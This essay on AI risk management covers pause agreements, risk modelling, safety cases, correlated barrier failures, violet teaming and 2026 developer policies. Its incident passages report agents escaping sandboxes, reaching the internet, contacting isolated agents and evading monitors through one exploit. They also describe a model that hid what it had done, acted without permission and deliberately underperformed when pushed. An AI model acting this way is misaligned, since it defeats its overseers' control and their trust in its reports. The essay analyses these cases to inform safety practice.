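The AI Futures Project has proposed that the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040, which is about three times as long as the model's standard case allows and nearly twice as long as its case with cheap monitoring allows. The comparison is rough because the payoffs to each country are invented and compute may grow more slowly by then. The true limit might also be shorter, because the model counts the cost of monitoring but not the military secrets that inspectors might learn, which have often been the bigger obstacle to arms control. Two countries with equal compute would also have less time to react, since a rival six months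 behind would catch up in 4.4 months.

The stock of unused computing power, called the compute overhang, causes a different problem when the pause ends. After a year's pause, a laboratory has four times as much compute, and if it puts the usual share into research, it will advance much faster than it would have before the pause. The AI Futures Project warns that an international agreement could therefore end in a very fast takeoff. Bostrom adds that people would have missed the chance to get used to weaker systems and learn from them.

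In these models, faster progress after a pause can reduce the total risk. Gan considers a 12-month pause at the start during which nobody learns anything about safety. The early models are not very dangerous, so waiting adds only 0.028 to the cumulative hazard. The laboratory then passes through the later, more dangerous stages more quickly, which removes 0.201, and the chance of catastrophe falls by nearly 5 percentage points. If the pause starts after about month 13, waiting adds more hazard than the later speed removes. The benefit also depends on the assumption that speed itself adds no danger. If the hazard of each step rises steeply with speed, the faster progress after the pause could make the total risk higher than it would be with no pause.

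Governments could limit how much of their accumulated compute laboratories may use after a pause. In the learn-then-replay plan, the laboratory uses an eighth of its compute to return to its original pace and spends the rest on safety. An agreement could set such a limit in advance to prevent a race when the pause ends. It could also restrict the number of new chips during the pause, which would reduce the overhang and give each side more time to respond to cheating. Inspectors would then have to look for undeclared data centres as well as audit the known ones, and both countries would give up computing power that they could have used for medicine, business and other purposes.

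## Building risk management into AI development

Slowing AI development makes people safer only if they learn something useful in the extra time and act on it. Industries that handle dangerous machinery have a routine for this that starts with listing hazards and ends with deciding whether to proceed. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) adapts this routine to AI. The central part of the routine is risk modelling, which means setting out the steps by which a hazard could lead to harm and estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be.

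### One hazard from design to decision

Suppose a developer plans to train an AI agent that repairs software. The agent will attempt 100,000 tasks in training and will need to install software packages, so the first design lets it use a server that fetches them from the internet. Before building anything, the safety team lists what could go wrong, considering what the agent could reach, what a very capable agent could do with that access, and what a clumsy one could break. One hazard is that the agent could get onto the internet through the package server and attack another organisation, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

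Next, the team works out how the hazard could lead to serious harm. An event tree starts from the hazard and branches into the events that might follow. A fault tree starts from the harm and works back to the failures that would have to occur together to cause it. The table shows one path, with invented figures.

| Step | First design | Revised design |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts to break out during training | 100 | 100 |
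| Chance that an attempt reaches the internet | 1 in 10 | 1 in 200 |
| Chance that nobody stops the agent in time | 1 in 10 | 1 in 50 |
| Chance that the attack then does severe damage | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Expected number of severe attacks | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

The first design therefore carries about a 1% chance of a severe attack. The team should decide how much risk is tolerable before it sees this result, because afterwards it will be tempted to choose a limit that the design already meets. Touzet and colleagues describe one arrangement in which developers model the risk, independent experts audit the modelling, and regulators compare the result with a limit they have already set. If the limit is 1 in 10,000, the first design's risk is 100 times the limit.

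Removing a hazard is usually better than guarding against it. In this example, the team could copy the packages to an internal repository and disconnect the agent from the internet, which makes an escape twenty times less likely. An automatic monitor that pauses suspicious runs makes an escaped agent five times less likely to continue. Together, these changes reduce the risk to the limit.

These improvements are still estimates, so the team tests them by having other agents try to break out. To be 95% confident that no more than 1 attempt in 200 succeeds, it needs about 600 failed attempts in a row, because a 1-in-200 success rate would produce such a run only about 5% of the time (0.995⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Failures by a weaker agent, or by one that isn't really trying, are much less informative. The team can't test the chance of severe damage this way, so that figure remains a judgement.

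The team then writes a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* suggests that safety cases could be used in both companies' own rules and government regulation. The team's safety case might rest on four claims: that the team has found the important hazards, that the agent can't easily escape, that the monitor works, and that the damage estimate is sound. If the team is 95% sure of each claim and the claims are independent, it can be only 81% sure of all four. To be 95% sure of all four, it would have to be almost 99% sure of each.

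Finally, someone decides whether to proceed, preferably a person with no financial stake in the launch date. The decision applies only to the system the team examined. If the agent becomes more capable or gets a new tool, the developer returns to the list of hazards.

### When barriers fail together

The combined protection from several barriers is harder to estimate than the table makes it look. If a sandbox, a network perimeter and a monitor each fail one time in ten, and their failures are independent, an agent gets past all three in one attempt in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

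Now suppose that one administrator password opens all three barriers, and that the agent has this password in 5% of attempts. Each barrier still fails 10% of the time overall, which means that it fails about 5.3% of the time when the agent does not have the password. All three then fail in

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 5%

of attempts, which is fifty times as often as before.

| Chance of the shared cause | Failure rate of each barrier | All three fail |
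|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 10% | 1.07% |
| 5% | 10% | 5.01% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% |

Testers who examine one barrier at a time would measure 10% in every row, so they also have to attack the whole system. Adding more barriers may not help much. If the shared cause has a 1% chance of occurring, a fourth barrier that the same password opens lowers the total only from 1.07% to 1.01%. Halving the chance that someone gets the password would lower the total to about 0.6%.

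Backup power systems at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan failed from a shared cause in 2011. An earthquake cut the plant off from the electricity grid, the tsunami that followed disabled nearly all of the backups at once, and three reactors melted down.

A single cause can also defeat more than one safeguard in an AI system. The reasoning that removed Claude Mythos 5's restraint, for example, would also have got it past a monitor. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found another weakness when they reviewed OpenAI's internal system. Agents could have used one exploit to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored.

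### What the record of other industries shows

Touzet and colleagues say that risk modelling helped make industries such as nuclear power and aviation dramatically safer. The accident figures are consistent with this but do not isolate the effect of modelling.

American engineers completed the first large risk model of nuclear plants in 1975, using event trees and fault trees. It gained influence after 1979, when a combination of equipment failures and human errors partly melted a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Older methods had struggled to predict such combinations. By 1979, two American power reactors had partly melted in roughly 500 reactor-years of operation. None has melted in the more than 4,000 reactor-years since, though at the earlier rate about 16 would have. But operators also retrained staff and redesigned control rooms after the accident, so modelling explains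 only part of the improvement.

The 1975 model probably underestimated the risk from the world's reactors. It put the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Since then there have been three such accidents worldwide, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in roughly 20,000 reactor-years. If the estimate had been right for every reactor, the chance of three or more accidents would have been about 8%. The model covered American designs, so the accidents don't clearly refute it, but they show that even a detailed calculation can guarantee little.

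Aviation authorities moved towards systematic risk management between the late 1990s and the 2010s. Compliance with fixed design rules had not prevented accidents that arose from combinations of people, procedures and machines. Airlines and manufacturers now have to look for hazards and estimate their likelihood and severity. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT calculated that the chance of a passenger dying in an accident or attack after boarding a commercial flight fell from 1 in 350,000 in 1968–77 to 1 in 2.7 million in 1998–2007, and to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22. The risk halved every decade before the change and fell by a factor of about two and a half per decade afterwards. The faster fall is modest evidence for the new approach, since engines, navigation and training were improving too.

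The US Navy has perhaps the clearest before-and-after safety record. It lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963. After the last of these, the *Thresher*, it started a programme called SUBSAFE to keep hulls watertight and make sure that a flooded boat can recover. It has lost one submarine since, the *Scorpion* in 1968, which the programme had not certified. According to Touzet and colleagues, SUBSAFE certifies a boat only on evidence that inspectors can verify, such as measurements and tests. It excludes probabilistic estimates because nobody can verify them.

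SUBSAFE takes a deterministic approach, in which a design must survive specified failures however unlikely they are. Similarly, an airliner must be able to climb safely after losing an engine at the worst moment of take-off. In a probabilistic approach, analysts try to identify all the ways an accident could happen and estimate how likely each one is. Touzet and colleagues find some mixture of the two in all five industries they study. Neither approach protects against a danger that people underestimated from the start. The Fukushima plant's owners had prepared for waves of less than 6 metres, but the tsunami was about 14 metres high.

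### Why AI is harder, and how precaution can misfire

Nuclear engineers can list the ways a pipe might break, calculate what would follow and check their calculations against decades of operating experience. Independent regulators can shut a plant down. AI developers have much less information for assessing risk. They train a model instead of designing its parts, so they cannot inspect the parts separately. A general-purpose model can also behave in too many ways for anyone to list every possible accident. Models also sometimes search for ways around their safety rules, which reactors do not do.

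There is also no safe way to test a real loss of control. Touzet and colleagues say the probability of AI's most severe risks must be zero. They conclude that AI needs deterministic guarantees against these risks, and they recommend research on provably safe systems. The research seems worthwhile, but the target is unrealistic for today's models. Other industries do not meet it either, because a proof covers only the conditions it specifies.

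Developers can still borrow many practices, such as separating their barriers, recording near misses and giving someone the authority to stop a run. Touzet and colleagues point out that capability tests are only inputs to this work, since a score does not measure the chance or size of any harm.

Precaution can also do harm if people consider only one hazard. After Fukushima, Germany permanently shut eight of its seventeen reactors in 2011 and closed the rest by 2023. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated that fossil fuels replaced much of the lost power and that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. German reactors did not face tsunamis like the one that flooded Fukushima, though supporters of the closures also had other concerns, such as nuclear waste. The equivalent mistake in AI would be blocking a fairly safe system without asking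 what people would use in its place.

### Violet teaming

Titus and Russell want developers to consider such trade-offs during design. Their method, violet teaming, extends a set of team roles from computer security. A red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses, a blue team builds the defences, and a purple team does both. A violet team does the same, but must also consider how people will use the system and whether it benefits the public. The technologist Aviv Ovadya introduced the term in 2023.

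The difference between a purple team and a violet team matters when a defence works but causes other problems. Suppose a tool for designing proteins receives a million harmless requests and 100 dangerous ones. A filter that catches 99% of the dangerous requests and wrongly blocks 2% of the harmless ones would stop 99 dangerous requests and 20,000 harmless ones. A purple team might count this as a success, but a violet team would also have to ask whether the blocked researchers will switch to a tool with no filter, and whether a quick human review could clear most of their requests.

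Titus and Russell propose a project like this for software that designs genetic circuits, which are sets of genes that control a cell's behaviour. Developers would train the software to avoid sequences associated with virulence or transmissibility, then compare it with an unrestricted version on both usefulness and danger. That would be a good test, but they report no results. The related work they cite, such as an American military programme to make AI harder to deceive, is mainly technical and does not test whether thinking about public benefit changes the outcome.

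Some of the components, such as removing hazardous training data, have better evidence behind them, and red teams regularly find flaws that developers then repair. The social part is still unproven. It also requires someone to decide what benefits the public, and a team that works for the developer may reach answers that suit the developer.

### What AI developers do now

OpenAI bases many of its decisions on capability thresholds. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires adequate safeguards before release for "High" models, which could amplify existing routes to severe harm. For "Critical" models, which could open up new routes, it also requires safeguards during development. In September 2026, OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first Critical model for cybersecurity. It released a version that refuses advanced requests for cyberattacks and limited the full capabilities to a small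 group of testers. These restrictions make misuse by customers harder but do little about a model that misbehaves inside the company.

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will manage the risks of its models. The new version relies on safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor and Transformer reported that it also dropped a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, and that Anthropic would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. That condition could make pauses rare, since Amodei says that American AI companies are seldom more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

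On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no particular incident prompted the decision. ANI's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* adds that the company has moved more than 100 employees to safety and security work and fixed over 18,000 security issues. Neither number shows how much safer its models are. The delay shows that a company may do more than its written policy requires, but it could equally do less once the policy no longer binds it.

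OpenAI has paused more abruptly. In August, it announced a two-week pause in part of its training after the attack on Hugging Face. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, calls the September pause the company's second in three months. It lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During that time, teams of agents tried to break out of OpenAI's research systems. They escaped sandboxes, moved between machines, reached the live internet and communicated with agents the company meant to isolate them from. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

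An 11-day pause can therefore produce useful knowledge, which is some support for pausing to do a specific job, but the pause does not show that the job was finished. OpenAI says it found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors, so more difficult routes may exist. It also says it has patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards that METR and Redwood found in their separate review, but The Straits Times reports that the two organisations had not verified those fixes.

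OpenAI also decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had done, and it sometimes went ahead without asking permission. These flaws also made it a poor product. Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision as part of the normal course of business. A company would reveal more about its caution by holding back a model that customers badly wanted and that was dangerous mainly to other people.

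### Safety cases before training

The July attack happened during testing, so a safety case written just before release would have come too late. On 29 September OpenAI proposed safeguards for reinforcement learning, the training stage in which its agents had learned some of their worst behaviours. The safeguards include reviewing training tasks, penalising models that cheat, keeping records that agents cannot alter, and automatically pausing a run when a monitor detects danger. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* reports that OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The proposal did not cover deployment.

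By mid-November OpenAI had gone further. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before employees can use a research model, and another before public release. The company trains frontier models without live internet access and monitors all internal uses that involve tools. These changes address weaknesses that the July attack exposed. But the reviewers are mainly OpenAI's own staff and a committee of its foundation's board. Outside evaluators have some access, but they cannot refuse permission as an aviation regulator can.

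On 30 November, OpenAI proposed a common rule for the industry that would limit how far AI may surpass human abilities (Anews, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). The limits would rise only as developers showed that their safeguards had improved, and the first would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model. To compare models, OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text, together with other tests. Perplexity is easy to measure, but two models with the same score could have learned very different behaviours in later training, so the other tests would matter more.

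Some of this safety work is automated. The agents that attacked OpenAI's systems did research that would have taken people much longer, and discovered a serious flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. OpenAI also recommends using agents to check training tasks. Automation could help safety research keep up with capabilities, but it adds another shared cause of failure, because a model and its checker may miss the same problems. A checker might also hold back deliberately, which Astra was able to do when researchers pushed it to.

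Developers can limit this problem by giving AI tasks whose results people can verify. For example, engineers can test an escape route that an agent reports, but if it reports that no route exists, they have only its claim and a record of its search. The answers to most of the hardest alignment questions are similarly hard to verify, such as whether a model would still behave well once it could get away with behaving badly.

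As of December 2026, most of these commitments are still voluntary. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI (2026) explains how its practices meet California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. The framework covers models in public use but applies to internal models only in some cases, even though the worst incidents of 2026 began inside companies. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027.

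Amodei wants Congress to require risk assessments before companies train a new frontier model or use it internally, and to give the authorities power to block dangerous releases. He also proposes a 60-to-90-day wait before a much more capable model may help improve its successors. Anthropic has begun a voluntary 14-day wait. President Trump, by contrast, said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

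### Commercial pressure and false assurance

OpenAI cites its September pause as a reason for common standards because a company that stops alone bears all the disadvantages of stopping. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI's own rules already let it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, as long as the overall level of risk does not rise. That condition is hard to check because each company could argue that its own release adds little to the danger others have already created, even though the total risk could still grow.

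Anthropic went public in November and warned investors that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests. Actualno, a Bulgarian news site, points out that both companies kept releasing frontier models during the autumn, including two from Anthropic in the month it announced its delay. Investors did not seem to mind the delay. The company's shares closed almost 16% higher that day, though one day's trading is little evidence of whether they would tolerate a year-long pause.

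Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk from building AI depends largely on the choices of developers and societies, and is not a fixed chance of disaster like a roll of the dice. He has long argued that a careful company can also improve the rest of the industry by getting firms to compete on safety. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that carelessness makes things worse and that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems. But he thinks Anthropic's best practices are far from adequate for superintelligence, and that its approach speeds up the race it hopes to improve. Good engineering has reduced dangers that engineers understood, but whether it would be enough for AI depends on how hard alignment turns out to be, which neither writer can yet show.

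Critics of Amodei's proposals also worry that heavy regulation would protect established companies from new competitors. This concern supports basing duties on what a model can do and keeping incumbents from writing the tests, but it is a weaker reason to leave the most capable models unregulated, since very few companies can afford to build them.

A safety case can add to the danger if people trust it too much. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Engineers and officials had finished a safety case for the fleet the year before, but they missed the hazard that probably caused the fire. An independent review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found they had treated the safety case largely as paperwork because they assumed an aircraft that had flown for over thirty years must be safe.

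The safety engineer Nancy Leveson, whose criticism Touzet and colleagues discuss, thinks the format encourages this mistake. People who set out to prove that a system is safe look for supporting evidence, and a persuasive argument can discourage them from looking for accidents they have not considered. She wants them to try to show that the system is unsafe. AI makes the problem worse, because developers often replace a claim they cannot test with one they can. For example, they might replace "the agent will not attack outsiders" with "the agent did not attack outsiders in our simulations", which is a much weaker claim if the agent can recognise a simulation.

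Unjustified confidence also encourages companies to take more risk. If a safeguard halves the chance of disaster per task and a company responds by giving its agents ten times as many tasks, the total risk rises fivefold.

### The doomed rock climber

Even a safeguard that works might make the eventual disaster worse. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, a paper subtitled "A Climb to Armageddon?", compare AI to a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher, so she will fall further, and it would be kinder to refuse. Applied to AI, their argument runs as follows:

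1. A safety failure will occur at some point. (They define a failure as an event that kills at least 10,000 people.)
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
3. Safety measures mean that we should expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails.
4. We should not do what we expect to make things worse.
5. Therefore, we should not add safety measures.

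They present this as a puzzle and invite readers to say which premise is false. They do not apply it to every precaution. Sterilising a scalpel, for example, does not lead to more dangerous scalpels.

One objection to the first premise is that safety might improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that safeguards depend on fallible people, that near-perfect safety requires far more precision than destruction does, and that even a small lapse could be disastrous once systems are powerful enough. These are good reasons to doubt that safeguards will work forever, but they do not make failure certain.

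The third premise can be true while the conclusion is false, because other failures can follow the first. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that a terrorist plans to destroy a village, a town and a city, and you can save only the village. Saving it makes the first attack bigger, because the town is now the first target, but reduces the total harm. They reply that AI may be different, because a small disaster might lead people to prevent the larger ones.

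This disagreement comes down to two probabilities. Suppose an early accident does 1 unit of harm and a later one would do 100. Without a safeguard, the early accident happens, and there is a probability s that it leads people to fix the problem for good. The expected harm is 1 + 100(1 − s). With a safeguard, the early accident does not happen, and there is a probability h that the safeguard also prevents the later one. The expected harm is then 100(1 − h), so the safeguard is better if

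h > s − 0.01.

If there is a 60% chance that a small accident would teach people a lasting lesson, the safeguard is worth having if it has more than a 59% chance of holding. The events of 2026 suggest that s, the chance of a lasting lesson, is well below one. OpenAI changed a great deal after July, but another of its agents escaped on 20 September. But that attack killed nobody, and a disaster with 10,000 deaths would probably provoke a much stronger reaction.

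Other people expect a failure and try to limit the damage. Cappelen and colleagues accept that ordinary measures of this kind can be valuable but doubt that any would contain a very powerful system. They also worry that some measures would make both early and late failures more likely, including the late ones that would do most of the harm. Still, they admit that handles fixed to the cliff could be a good idea, because the climber could also grab them as she fell. An automatic shutdown that works on both weak and strong systems would be like those handles.

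The argument is weakest against precautions that stop AI from becoming more capable. If developers limit capability, or halt until safeguards improve, AI will probably be less powerful when it first fails, so the third premise is false for these measures. Cappelen and colleagues themselves mention bans on some research and restrictions on hardware as possible conclusions. OpenAI's proposed limits could work this way if developers stop at each one until they can show that it is safe to continue. But if the limits rise whenever a model passes a test, and the tests miss what matters, the limits will only help AI become more powerful before it fails.
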